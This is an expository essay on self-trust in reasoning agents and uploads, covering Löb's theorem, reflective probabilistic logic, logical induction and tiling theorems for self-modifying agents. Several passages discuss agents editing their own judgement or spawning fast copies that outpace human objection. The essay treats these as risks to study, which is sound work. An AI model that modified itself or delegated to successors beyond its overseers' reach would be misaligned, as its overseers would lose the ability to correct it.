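A machine's ignorance of its own code can allow it to know, without contradiction, that it is truthful. Löb's theorem requires sentences that refer to the reasoner's own beliefs, and a machine that doesn't know its code may have no way to construct them. In the theories that Reinhardt studied, "I know that" is an operator placed before a sentence, like "not". The diagonal lemma doesn't apply to this operator, because the lemma works on properties of coded sentences that arithmetic can define. Koellner notes that treating knowledge as such a property instead makes the theory inconsistent under fairly general conditions. Learning one's own code has the same effect, because "program e prints p" is a statement of arithmetic.

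Alexander shows that either kind of self-knowledge is possible without the other. A machine that knows exactly what follows from arithmetic and the five conditions knows that it is truthful. It can even know that it is a machine, as Reinhardt conjectured and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. Carlson's machine knows that some program matches it but not which one, just as someone at a raffle can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which. Carlson's theorem keeps all the strong assumptions about knowledge, including introspection and known truthfulness.

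Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs the opposite case. For each number n, he writes down a set of axioms that includes logic, arithmetic and the statement "I know exactly what program n prints". A computer can turn n into another program that prints everything that follows from these axioms. By Kleene's recursion theorem, the two programs have the same output for some n. For that n, a machine that knows exactly what follows from the axioms also knows exactly what program n prints, so the statement is true of that machine. Programmers use the same technique to write programs that print their own source code.

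This machine keeps closure and introspection, and knows that both hold of it. Alexander proves from outside the machine that everything it knows is true, but the machine does not know this. Because it knows its own code, it also meets Smullyan's conditions, so Löb's theorem applies to it. If an upload were such a reasoner, she could read her own code but could not know in advance that her verdict on a plan she had not yet evaluated would be correct.

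She could not do it for an endless series of successors either. Alexander also describes results about groups of machines arranged in an order. If the order has no endless descent, so that moving repeatedly to a lower machine always reaches the bottom after finitely many moves, then there are machines that all know one another's exact codes and that each know the machines below them are truthful. If the order does contain an endless descent, no machines that know some elementary facts about computable orderings can have all this knowledge. So a lineage of such machines, in which each one knows that its successor is truthful, has to end. The agents that started with the system T₇ and had to use a weaker system at each rewrite faced the same limit.

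### How well these assumptions fit a person

Koellner emphasises that the idealised knower is unrealistic, because most tautologies have more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles, and no actual agent could read them. He assumes such a knower anyway, to be as generous as possible to those who argue that the mind outstrips every machine. He also considers only the mind's mathematical output. But as with the argument about the cure, an upload would not need to be logically omniscient to run into the problem with S, because the argument about S takes only four short steps.

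The assumption that everything the machine knows is true causes a bigger problem. It holds for knowledge in the ordinary sense, since no one can know something false. But an upload's code determines only what she will assert, and some of her assertions will be wrong. So from "I am program e" she can infer only "I assert p exactly if program e prints p". To derive the contradiction, she would also have to believe that all her assertions are true, and she has good reason not to believe this even without a theorem.

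She might try to regain full confidence by limiting it to a narrower set of conclusions. Suppose she considers only mathematical statements that she would endorse after a month of checking, alone in a sealed room with no new information. Her code and starting state determine which statements those are, so the results are a matter of arithmetic. Even if this procedure has never produced an error, can she be certain that it never will?

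Let R be the sentence "the sealed-room procedure will never endorse R". If the procedure endorsed R, R would be false and the procedure would have erred. If she is certain that the procedure never errs, she can conclude that it will never endorse R, which is R itself. But if she is still certain of this in the room, she will presumably make the same argument there and endorse R. So she can't be certain that the procedure never errs, at least where R is concerned. She can still believe R outside the room, because the beliefs she forms there don't go through the procedure.

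An upload also won't be mathematically certain which program she is. She will have learned it from the engineers or from a screen, and either could be wrong. Shapiro argues that this kind of knowledge is still possible, because the theorems show only that an idealised version of a person cannot prove that it is a particular machine. The person could still have very good inductive evidence that they are that machine. Similarly, an upload could have excellent evidence that she is program e and that her mathematics is reliable. But the proof of the contradiction assumes that she can rely on both claims without exception, which the evidence doesn't justify.

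### Stepping outside the system

Believing R at breakfast is an example of something mathematicians often do. They use a formal system, then examine the system itself, judge that it is sound, and accept statements that it cannot prove. Peano arithmetic does not prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that also covers sets of numbers, does. Second-order arithmetic does not prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic proves it. Koellner describes how this pattern continues up through the systems of set theory, where each system proves a truth that the previous one could not but leaves a new one unproved.

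In work published in 1939, Alan Turing studied a more direct way to reach stronger systems. One starts with a system T, adds the axiom "T is consistent", then adds the axiom that this enlarged system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all the axioms so far and continue from there. Solomon Feferman later developed such progressions with stronger axioms called reflection principles, which assert soundness. The axioms that lead from T₀ to T₁ are of this kind.

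Cheng calls it an illusion to think that believing T is consistent is enough to justify the whole climb. A consistent system can still be unsound. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system includes Peano arithmetic, so it proves that it is itself inconsistent. Adding the true statement that it is consistent therefore produces a contradiction. To be sure that the climb is safe, one has to begin with a stronger assumption called 1-consistency. Roughly, it means that whenever T proves that some number passes a mechanical test, such a number exists. This implies every consistency statement in the series "T is consistent", "T plus that statement is consistent", and so on. So the climber gains no trust on the way up, because she must start with enough to cover all these steps.

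Feferman thought that this initial trust is already implicit in accepting the system, and that the stronger systems make its assumptions explicit. Philosophers call this implicit commitment. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) develops a formal account of it, in which anyone who accepts a system S is also committed to uniform reflection for S. This principle states that, for any property S can express and any number n, if S proves that n has the property, then n has it.

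A person might deny that accepting a formal system commits her to believing it is sound. She could accept each theorem of arithmetic as she works through its proof, but have no opinion about the infinitely many theorems she will never see. Or she might use a weak system because she distrusts anything stronger, and be surprised to hear that this commits her to a stronger one. Even if she is committed to the system's soundness, she may not be justified in believing it. Someone who accepts an unsound system is equally committed to its soundness, and once she sees what follows from that commitment, she may do better to stop accepting the system.

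An upload who rightly accepts S can also accept that S is sound, but her reasoning then goes beyond S. Gödel's argument shows why. Suppose someone writes down a system and claims that she sees with certainty that all its axioms and rules are correct, and that it contains all the mathematics she accepts. If she sees that the system is correct, she also sees that it is consistent, which the system cannot prove. So she accepts something the system doesn't contain, which contradicts her claim. She can add the statement that the system is consistent, but the same argument then applies to the larger system.

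An upload might hope to avoid this with a printout of her code, since it would describe all of her reasoning. Suppose she saves a copy of herself at noon, and at one o'clock she considers the statement "everything that the noon copy would accept, if it went on thinking undisturbed, is true". If the noon copy would also come to accept this statement when left undisturbed, then the statement is part of the reasoning it endorses, and the argument about S applies to the copy if it reasons carefully enough. Otherwise, the upload must have learned something since noon that changed her mind. She then trusts her noon self because of reasoning that her noon self didn't have. To trust her one o'clock self in the same way, she would need a printout of her one o'clock code and more time to think.

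An upload could feel that her reasoning has no limits, because she can step outside any system someone shows her and see that it is sound. Gödel warned against drawing that conclusion. He wrote that if the human mind is equivalent to a finite machine that cannot completely understand its own functioning, the mind would mistake this inability for boundlessness.

### Beliefs about a logic from outside it

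*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes using the outside position. It argues that every agent that applies a logic to the world must already hold some beliefs about the logic that are not part of it. Before an agent can act on one of its own proofs, it needs an interpretation that connects the symbols to things in its environment, and it has to assume that what it proves will be true under that interpretation. This assumption cannot be a theorem of the logic, because the logic does not describe the interpretation.

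According to the author, this removes the obstacle. If agent A already assumes that proofs in its logic L lead to true conclusions, it can extend that assumption to proofs in L from any other source. It can then have an assistant with more computing power find proofs, and rely on the results.

A critic replied that the proposal just produces a bigger system, L′, which is L plus the belief that L is sound. An agent that uses L′ can trust agents that use only L, but it cannot trust agents that use L′, including itself, because it does not believe that L′ is sound. If the extra belief is instead "L together with this very belief is sound", the system is inconsistent, as T* was.

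The author answered that A doesn't need its assistant B to believe that the logic is sound, only to produce valid proofs in L. B could shuffle symbols without believing anything, or even hold extra beliefs that contradict each other, as long as A accepts only the proofs in L. The author also objected to the critic's notion of trust, arguing that a definition is bad if it means an agent cannot trust itself. People do trust themselves, at least in their logical reasoning, and an agent that didn't would waste its time second-guessing everything it did.

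The critic took trusting an agent to mean being willing to let it carry out critical tasks, and therefore to let it act on proofs that one hasn't seen. The critic also distinguished the principles that guide an agent's actions from those it explicitly endorses. On this view, a chess program acts on the rules of chess without endorsing them, and a logical agent likewise acts on a logic that it cannot endorse in general. The critic therefore thought that the proposal restated the obstacle instead of removing it, and asked for an agent design that would behave differently. The author promised a more formal treatment. In a later comment, the critic admitted being wrong to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, but still did not claim to understand the proposal.

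The author's answer works for a single act of delegation. Suppose an upload believes that L is sound and starts a copy that may act only on proofs in L. She has good reason to rely on the copy, whether or not it thinks L is sound. But suppose the copy wants to start a second copy under the same rule. To justify this as she did, it would have to use the belief that L is sound, which is not a theorem of L. The copy would then be acting on something other than a proof in L, so the upload's trust in L does not cover that decision. She could forbid such decisions, but then the copy would lack a power that she has and could not continue the series. If she allowed them, she would have to trust L′.

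The proposal still usefully describes how people reason. A person mostly relies on her judgement without treating "my judgement is sound" as a premise, and she can keep doing this after reading her own code. But she cannot use this habit as an argument for running the copy, since she would rely on her judgement in the same way if it were poor.

### "I am mostly right"

People think they are usually right but still expect to find mistakes, like an author who stands by every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain errors. The philosopher David Makinson described this situation, known as the preface paradox, in 1965. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each has a 99 percent chance of being true, and errors occur independently. The chance that all 300 are true is only about 5 percent. So she is right to believe each claim and also right to believe that at least one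 is false, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

To keep all of them, she has to give up closure as a general rule, although all the theorems so far rely on it. She can still use it for short arguments from premises she is very sure of. But the longer the argument and the more premises it has, the less confidence she can carry over to the conclusion. Some philosophers would avoid the paradox by saying that she only thinks each claim very likely, rather than fully believing it. Either way, she cannot treat everything she accepts as a fixed premise for unlimited deduction.

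An upload who thinks she is mostly right can therefore know her own code without contradiction. The sentence R states that the sealed-room procedure will never endorse R. When she was certain that the procedure never errs, that certainty led her to endorse R, which made the procedure err. If she believes only that it rarely errs, she cannot rule out that it will endorse R. If it does, she will have made one of the mistakes she expected to make, and she can still think the procedure is good.

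She can believe the same of her copy. If the copy will make ten thousand decisions in a year, she can expect nearly all of them to be good and start it running without approving each one in advance. This may be enough for investments and correspondence, where one bad decision does little harm and later ones can make up for it. But she doesn't know which decisions will be bad, and one of them might be to edit how the copy weighs evidence. A mind with worse judgement would then make all the later decisions, and her reasons for thinking the copy is mostly right would be based on its record before the edit.

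## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

An upload who thinks her copy will be right 95 percent of the time is reasoning with degrees of confidence. Löb's theorem concerns what a reasoner proves or believes outright, so it might not apply to her. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2013 that it does not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses his observation as the starting point for new theorems about when an agent will not interfere with its future self.

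*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners who can search only for proofs of limited length, so being finite would not be enough for an upload to avoid the Löbian obstacle. If she does avoid it, it must be because her beliefs come in degrees.

### Where Löb's proof breaks down

The sulphur baths argument shows what goes wrong when beliefs are expressed as probabilities. Suppose the doctor tells an upload that the cure will work if she is ever at least 80 percent confident that it will. A native of the island then tells her, "If you are ever at least 90 percent confident that I'm a knight, the cure will work." Let k be "this native is a knight". She starts as Smullyan's reasoner did.

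1. Suppose I am ever at least 90.1 percent confident of k. Then I am equally confident of what the native said, because the two are equivalent.
2. I know my own confidence to within a tenth of a percentage point. So I am practically certain that my confidence in k is at least 90 percent.
3. From these two beliefs I become about 90 percent confident that the cure will work.
4. That is more than the doctor's 80 percent, so the cure will work.

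She has now shown that the cure will work if she is ever at least 90.1 percent confident of k. But the native set the threshold at 90 percent, so his claim also covers a confidence of 90.05 percent, which her argument doesn't. She therefore can't conclude that he is a knight, and the rest of the original argument depends on that conclusion. Knowing her own confidence more precisely would narrow the gap, but she would need perfect precision to close it.

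Introspection, axiom 4 in the formal version, is the step that fails. Armstrong replaced it with a slightly weaker condition. If the probability of φ is at least 1 − a, the system is almost certain that this probability is at least 1 − a − b, where b can be any number above zero, however small. Because b is never zero, Löb's proof stops at the point where the upload got stuck.

Some other proof might still have worked, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample, a system that can disprove "0 = 1" and can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. This system can prove that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 90 percent. It can therefore prove "if I give '0 = 1' a probability of at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false first half is true. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then imply that the system can prove "0 = 1", which it can disprove.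 The system T cannot use the same argument, because it cannot prove that it never proves "0 = 1".

The conditional in the counterexample is true only because its first half never happens, but an upload wants to know about plans of which her copy really will be 90 percent confident. She shouldn't even want the conditional for those plans, because 90 percent confidence in a plan implies only that it will probably work. She would like to know whether about nine in ten of the things her copy is 90 percent sure of are true. Armstrong's argument removes one reason for thinking that she could never have this sort of trust, but it doesn't show how to get it.

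The small imprecision can't be avoided. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a modest set of axioms for a reasoner who assigns probabilities to statements about his own probabilities becomes inconsistent if we add "if I am certain of φ, I am certain that I am certain of φ". Let λ be the sentence "I am not certain of λ". If the reasoner were certain of λ, the new axiom would make him certain that he was certain of it, and therefore certain that λ is false. He can't be certain of both, so he isn't certain of λ. But this conclusion is λ itself, so he has proved λ. Since he is certain of whatever he proves, he is also certain of λ, which is a contradiction.

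People have the required imprecision, since no one can tell by introspection whether she is 90.05 or 90.1 percent confident. An upload with a detailed log of her own states might be able to determine her confidence much more precisely. But reading the log takes time and may change her confidence, so the number she finds is from a moment earlier and may differ from her current confidence.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

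Armstrong's counterexample needs a consistent system that can refer to its own probabilities. It isn't obvious that such systems exist, but Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that they do. Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, but a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities it assigns to them. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the 2013 result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem.

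In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 29 percent, it is true, and you should have assigned more. If you assign it 30 percent or more, it is false, and you should have assigned less. The solution is to assign it almost exactly 30 percent and be slightly unsure of the exact figure. You then think there is a 30 percent chance that your figure is slightly below 30 percent and a 70 percent chance that it is exactly 30 percent or slightly above.

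Christiano and his co-authors turned this into a general condition. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system actually gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the expression for that probability in the system's own language. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

- a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

In words, if the system assigns φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does. Someone who is 72 percent confident of rain would be certain that her confidence is between 71 and 73 percent, and also between 71.999 and 72.001 percent, but she need not be certain that it is exactly 72 percent.

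*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why the implication can't also hold in reverse. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1". If the implication held in both directions, the probability of G would be below 1 exactly if the system were certain that it was below 1. Being certain of that means being certain of G, so the probability would be below 1 exactly if it were 1, which is a contradiction.

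The proof that a suitable P exists matches each possible assignment of probabilities with the set of assignments that describe it correctly. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, which means that it describes itself correctly. No method could find such an assignment, because it must give probability 1 to everything that T proves and 0 to everything that T refutes, and no program can do this for a system as strong as arithmetic. Since an upload is a program, her own degrees of confidence can't meet the condition in full, however careful she is.

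A mind that did meet the reflection condition would also be unable to believe that it did. The walkthrough reports that a contradiction follows if P is certain of its own reflection condition, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends this from certainty to any positive probability. The reason involves the sentence G, which is true exactly when the system gives it a probability below 1. A system that meets the condition must give G probability 1, because if it gave G a lower probability, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain of G. If G were true and the system's probabilities were also coherent and met the condition, its probability for G would be below 1. The system would be certain of this and so would give G probability 1, which is a contradiction. Since the system is certain of G, it must give probability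 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and meet the condition, even though an outsider can see that the claim is true.

As with proof, the difficulty is in the general statement. Arithmetic can prove the conclusion of each particular proof, but not the principle that everything it proves is true. Similarly, a reflective P can be right about each of its own probabilities and still assign a low probability to the statement that it is right about all of them.

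Accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs do not guarantee sensible decisions either. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post described an agent choosing between options A and B. B is worth 5. A yields 10 unless a certain sentence is true, in which case it yields nothing. The agent assigns that sentence a probability of 10 percent, so A is worth about 9. But the condition allows the agent to be sure it will choose B and also to think that, if it did choose A, the sentence would more likely than not be true. The agent then values A at less than 5, so it always takes B and never finds out that it was wrong about A.

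Yudkowsky warned that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Someone would still have to produce a version that a computer could run, then show step by step that a self-modifying agent could use it. In 2013, no one had yet proved that self-trust was possible, although reasoning with probabilities had weakened the proofs against it.

These systems are idealised, so one might doubt that we can learn much about a human mind from their problems. A MIRI researcher addressed a similar doubt in a reply published by Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed the institute's work. According to the reply, the systems the researchers had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than humans do.

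### Trust that is too easy to come by

An agent can also trust itself too much, like the one in the procrastination paradox that never pressed its button, and reasoning with probabilities does not by itself prevent this.

Suppose an upload wants a backup of herself to exist eventually and doesn't mind when. She gets only one attempt, and if she makes it today, there is a 99 percent chance that the file will be good. If she waits, she will face the same choice tomorrow. Her confidence that waiting will turn out well equals the confidence she expects to have tomorrow, which seems a reasonable way to trust her future self.

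Today she is 100 percent confident that the backup will get made, and she expects to feel the same tomorrow. She gives making it now a 99 percent chance of success and waiting a 100 percent chance, so she waits. Tomorrow she compares the same two numbers and waits again. She never makes the backup, and she never notices a mistake, because her confidence each day matches her confidence the next and nothing in her rule ties it to whether the backup exists.

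A deadline would solve her problem. If the backup has to exist by day 30, waiting on day 30 has no chance of success, so she will make the backup that day, with a 99 percent chance of success. She can foresee this on day 29, so she gives waiting a 99 percent chance of success rather than 100. She can repeat the calculation for each earlier day and get the correct figure all the way back to day 1. Without a deadline, she has no last day from which to start the calculation.

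A small daily risk would help as well. Suppose her computer has a 0.1 percent chance each day of failing before she has made a backup. Waiting a day is then worth at most 99.9 percent of what she expects tomorrow. This loss compounds, so if she is still waiting after 5,000 days, her confidence at the start should have been below 1 percent. So she can't believe both that she will wait forever and that the backup will get made.

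Most human tasks have a deadline or a penalty for delay, if only because people die. An upload who expected to run indefinitely on reliable hardware would more often face tasks with neither, which are the dangerous kind. Deciding when to check her own mind for damage could easily be one of them.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a reasoner that can trust its future beliefs and could in principle run on a computer. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them daily while a slower process proves theorems. For a digit of π too far along for it to compute, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent.

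The paper defines such reasoners through betting. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 70 percent on some day, traders can buy or sell a share in φ for 70 cents that day, and the share pays a dollar if φ is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader who spotted a lasting pattern in the reasoner's mistakes could make such profits, so a logical inductor must eventually learn to correct every such pattern.

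One natural way to express self-trust is too strong as it stands: "If I learned that tomorrow I will give φ a probability above 90 percent, I would now give it at least about 90 percent." Let χ be the sentence "tomorrow I will give χ a probability below 90 percent". If I learned that tomorrow I will give χ a probability above 90 percent, I would know that χ is false, and should now give it a probability near 0.

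The paper's self-trust theorem avoids the problem by blurring the threshold. Let w be a weight that depends on the later probability of φ. It is 0 if that probability is at most p, it is 1 if the probability exceeds p by more than a small margin δ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Write 1(φ) for the number that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ for the reasoner's expectation on day n. Then:

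- Eₙ[w × 1(φ)] ≳ p × Eₙ[w]

The sign ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is 90 percent and the reasoner expects w to average 0.5, it must expect w × 1(φ) to average at least about 0.45. Roughly speaking, it expects that at least nine in ten of the claims its later self is over 90 percent sure of are true.

This says much more than that the reasoner expects no change of opinion on average. Imagine someone who gives φ a probability of 50 percent, and who expects that tomorrow she will be certain that φ is true if it is false and certain that it is false if it is true. Her expected opinion tomorrow is still 50 percent, although she would be mad to rely on it. The self-trust theorem excludes this in the long run. (Epistemologists study similar conditions on a person's present and future opinions.)

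Logical inductors also avoid part of the procrastination paradox. If a program never halts, an inductor learns not to expect it to halt within any computable number of days. So it would stop expecting the upload's backup by any particular date. But if T cannot prove that the backup will never exist, the inductor may still give some probability to "it will exist eventually", which is the belief that made waiting attractive.

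A logical inductor can learn to trust another reasoner too. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy working through the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones that he had no hope of verifying. Similarly, if a stream of statements is efficiently generated and all of them are provable, an inductor learns to believe new ones as they arrive, long before it sees proofs. This might help an upload trust a faster copy, but the guarantee covers only provable statements, and most of what she wants from the copy is good judgement about people, money and her own mind.

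The self-trust theorem only compares an algorithm's beliefs on day n with the same algorithm's beliefs on a later day. It does not apply if the upload edits how her copy weighs evidence, because the copy then runs a different algorithm. The theorem also concerns the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and a logical inductor forms beliefs but does not make decisions. *Logical Induction* proves that predictions are unbiased when the reasoner can find out how earlier cases went before it has to predict the next. On some sequences without such feedback, its predictions may be pure guesswork. An upload who makes her second edit before she knows whether the first was a good idea could easily be in that situation.

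There is also no reason to think that a human mind is a logical inductor. A woman who has for forty years underestimated how long every job will take would steadily lose money to anyone who noticed and bet against her.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues use a definition of trust that doesn't mention true beliefs. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. An upload can trust her copy in this sense while expecting it to make many mistakes, as long as no edit she could make looks better to her than leaving it alone.

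An agent can be described by its policy, a table of what it does in every situation it might face, with its memories counted as part of the situation. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, picks the action it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, so under most decision theories you would refuse. Under UDT you would pay, because a policy of paying gains $45 on average. An agent that already does what it would have committed to should have little reason to make binding commitments.

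In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. It is then easy to prove that modifying itself gains it nothing, but no later decision remains for it to trust. The main result, Theorem 3, therefore concerns UDT 1.0, in which the agent decides about one situation at a time and doesn't know what it will choose in the others. The theorem states that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, given five assumptions. Suppose that the agent will have to accept or decline an offer on Friday, and that on Monday it could edit itself so that it will decline. For this case the assumptions are:

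- Limited Self-Modification: an edit changes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and it can't force a further edit.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: making the edit is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it on Monday and then declining on Friday anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: consider the best combination of a Monday action and a Friday action. If the agent supposes only that on Friday it will do its part of that combination, whatever that is, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew the details.
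- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the Friday action that looks best when considered separately is also the one in the best combination.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that whatever it does, the UDT rule will have selected it.

The proof compares the edit with a series of alternatives, none of which is worse than the one before.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the edit is worth as much as pretending to edit and then declining.
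2. That is worth no more than the best Monday action that involves no editing, followed by declining.
3. This in turn is worth no more than the best Monday action combined with the best Friday action.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much if it knows only that it will do its part of the best combination on Friday.
5. By Action Coordination, doing its part is the same as doing whatever looks best to it on Friday.
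6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it already knows that it will do whatever looks best on Friday, so it can drop this condition.

The agent is left with the value of the best Monday action that does not change its Friday self, and the edit is worth no more than that. The agent never had to work out whether it would accept the offer.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Suppose the agent values accepting on Friday at 66 points and declining at 60, but suspects that it will sometimes get the comparison wrong. It might then value "whatever I choose on Friday" at only 64. An edit that forced it to accept would look worth 66, so it would make the edit. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this case out by assumption. Demski and colleagues admit the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they say it comes close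 to violating the Vingean principle.

They also call the limits on self-modification severe. They expect that these limits could be relaxed considerably, though not entirely if the agent has to learn from experience. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because at any finite time it has not yet seen all the consequences. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. To do this without contradiction, the agent would need something like the reflective probabilities of 2013, which no computer can calculate. They present all their theorems as preliminary sketches.

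### Would an upload meet the assumptions?

Of the theorem's assumptions, Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails most clearly. An upload can look up which program she is, but that program emulates a brain, and there is no reason to expect a brain to choose by UDT. Being certain of what the file contains therefore doesn't give her the knowledge the theorem requires.

The Limited Self-Modification condition also fails for nearly any edit worth worrying about. An edit that only scripted her reply to a single question would satisfy it, but turning down her fear of losing money would change what she does in thousands of situations, including later decisions about whether to edit herself again.

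The proof needs only a weaker form of Fine-Grained Fairness, in which an edit is worth no more to an upload than pretending to have made it. So it still holds if her edits might go wrong or hurt, since that would make them worth less than the pretence. It fails if she values an edit for something besides the behaviour it produces. For instance, she might want to stop grieving even if she would act no differently afterwards.

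Action Coordination depends largely on whether she can communicate with her later self. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. Under UDT 1.0, if the agent expects its other self to press red, it presses red too and gets only $5. An upload and a copy that could not exchange messages might both choose the worse option for the same reason. If she can leave herself a note, she can usually avoid this.

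Whether she has Faith in Joint Argmax varies from case to case. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes on Monday evidently doesn't expect her Friday self to choose well. But the assumption is easier to satisfy when the successor is wiser, whereas under the Vingean principle the successor's intelligence caused the trouble. If the copy wants what she wants and will have a century to think, "whatever the copy decides" may well seem better to her than any option she can name today.

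The five assumptions are sufficient for the theorem, but no one has shown that they are necessary, so an upload who fails some of them still may not want to edit herself. Meeting all five wouldn't make her right to leave herself alone, because the proof uses only the agent's own estimates of what its actions are worth. An agent with absurd beliefs could satisfy every assumption and not want to change itself.

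### When the agent misjudges its future choices

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, covers the case where the agent's estimates are only roughly right. If Faith in Joint Argmax holds up to an error of at most ε, the rest of the proof is unchanged, and the agent never prefers an edit by more than ε. With 66 points for a forced choice and 64 for a free one, ε is 2. Errors in Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure add to this bound.

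The follow-up then covers an agent that faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from the results. Under further conditions, its average error over all rounds so far shrinks to zero. This can happen even if the agent occasionally makes large mistakes. For example, if it blunders badly in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it blunders only seven times in the first million rounds, and the average still goes to zero. That might be good enough for running a business, but not for an upload editing her own judgement.

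The further conditions matter because an agent's choices may be correlated. Suppose that on Monday option A yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does on Friday, while option B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better whatever the agent does on Friday. But if an agent that chooses A tends to make the worse choice on Friday, and one that chooses B tends to make the better choice, A will usually yield 0.2 and B 0.8. One version of the result assumes that the choices are independent, which is doubtful for two decisions by the same brain. Another drops this assumption but guarantees only that the agent won't want to edit itself. The agent may still settle for a policy that is not the best available.

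In a third version, the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though at an ever lower rate. It doesn't have to try the edits themselves, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn what an edit is worth by acting as the edit would have forced it to. An upload might do something similar on a small scale by living for a month as though she had already made a change. This wouldn't work for a one-time decision, or for an edit that would change her behaviour in ways she can't foresee or imitate.

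All three versions still cover only edits that change a single decision, and the follow-up lists removing this restriction as an open problem. They also assume that the agent and its successor share one set of estimates, produced by one learning process. A successor with its own learning process would have different estimates, and the proof would have to be rewritten to compare the two sets. An upload who redesigned how her copy learns would create such a successor.

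## How do people come to trust their future selves, and how good is that trust?

People rely on their later selves every day without checking any theorem's assumptions. A woman who agrees in March to chair a meeting in June expects that she will have read the papers and will say roughly what she would now want said. She has chaired meetings before, and they went well enough. Her character changes slowly, and someone who was careful with other people's money last year is usually careful with it this year. By June she will also know what the auditors found, so on some questions she would rather rely on her June opinion than her present one. If she gets something wrong, the treasurer will probably point it out, and the committee can outvote her.

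Her record and steady character give her reason to think she will be about as reliable in June as she is now, and the auditors' report gives her reason to expect better. The committee limits the damage if she is wrong on both counts.

An upload who runs a copy of herself at a hundred times her speed has only some of this support. The copy starts with her character and her record, but it lives through a year in less than four days. By the time a friend at ordinary speed has read about one decision and objected to it, the copy may have made hundreds more. It could consult other copies, but they would share most of her blind spots.

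### Treating a later self as an expert

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person should treat her future self as an expert. Under his principle, which he named Reflection, if she supposes that she will later have a certain degree of confidence in a statement, she should on that supposition have the same confidence in it now. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes the principle as follows, where Cr₀ is her confidence now, Cr₁ is her confidence later, A is any statement and the bar means "given that":

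- Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Suppose a driver wonders on Monday whether a mountain pass will be open on Saturday. She will read the road report on Friday. She thinks there is a one in four chance it will leave her 90 percent confident that the pass will be open, and a three in four chance it will leave her 30 percent confident. Under Reflection, her confidence on Monday must be the weighted average of the two, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3, which is 45 percent. If she were 70 percent confident on Monday, she would expect the report to lower her confidence on average, so she might as well lower it now.

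Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. David Christensen's 1991 counterexample shows how the argument works and why most philosophers reject its conclusion. An imaginary drug, LSQ, makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman thinks there is an even chance that she will take it tomorrow. Reflection requires her to believe that if she is going to be 99 percent confident that she can fly, then she probably can. She sensibly refuses to believe this.

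A bookmaker offers her an even bet of 49.5 cents that she will take the drug. She thinks this is fair. If she doesn't take it, she loses 49.5 cents. If she does, she wins 49.5 cents, but once drugged she will happily pay 99 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she can fly, and so she is 49.5 cents down again. (Another bet, made today, covers the bookmaker in case she really can fly.)

She could avoid the loss by obeying Reflection, but then she would have to treat her future delusion as evidence about her arms. Briggs concludes that these bets reveal self-doubt, not incoherence. Incoherent beliefs cannot all be true, whereas a self-doubting person suspects, perhaps with excellent evidence, that her beliefs are or will be faulty. Nothing is wrong with the woman's beliefs today, and she loses money because of a future fault that she foresees.

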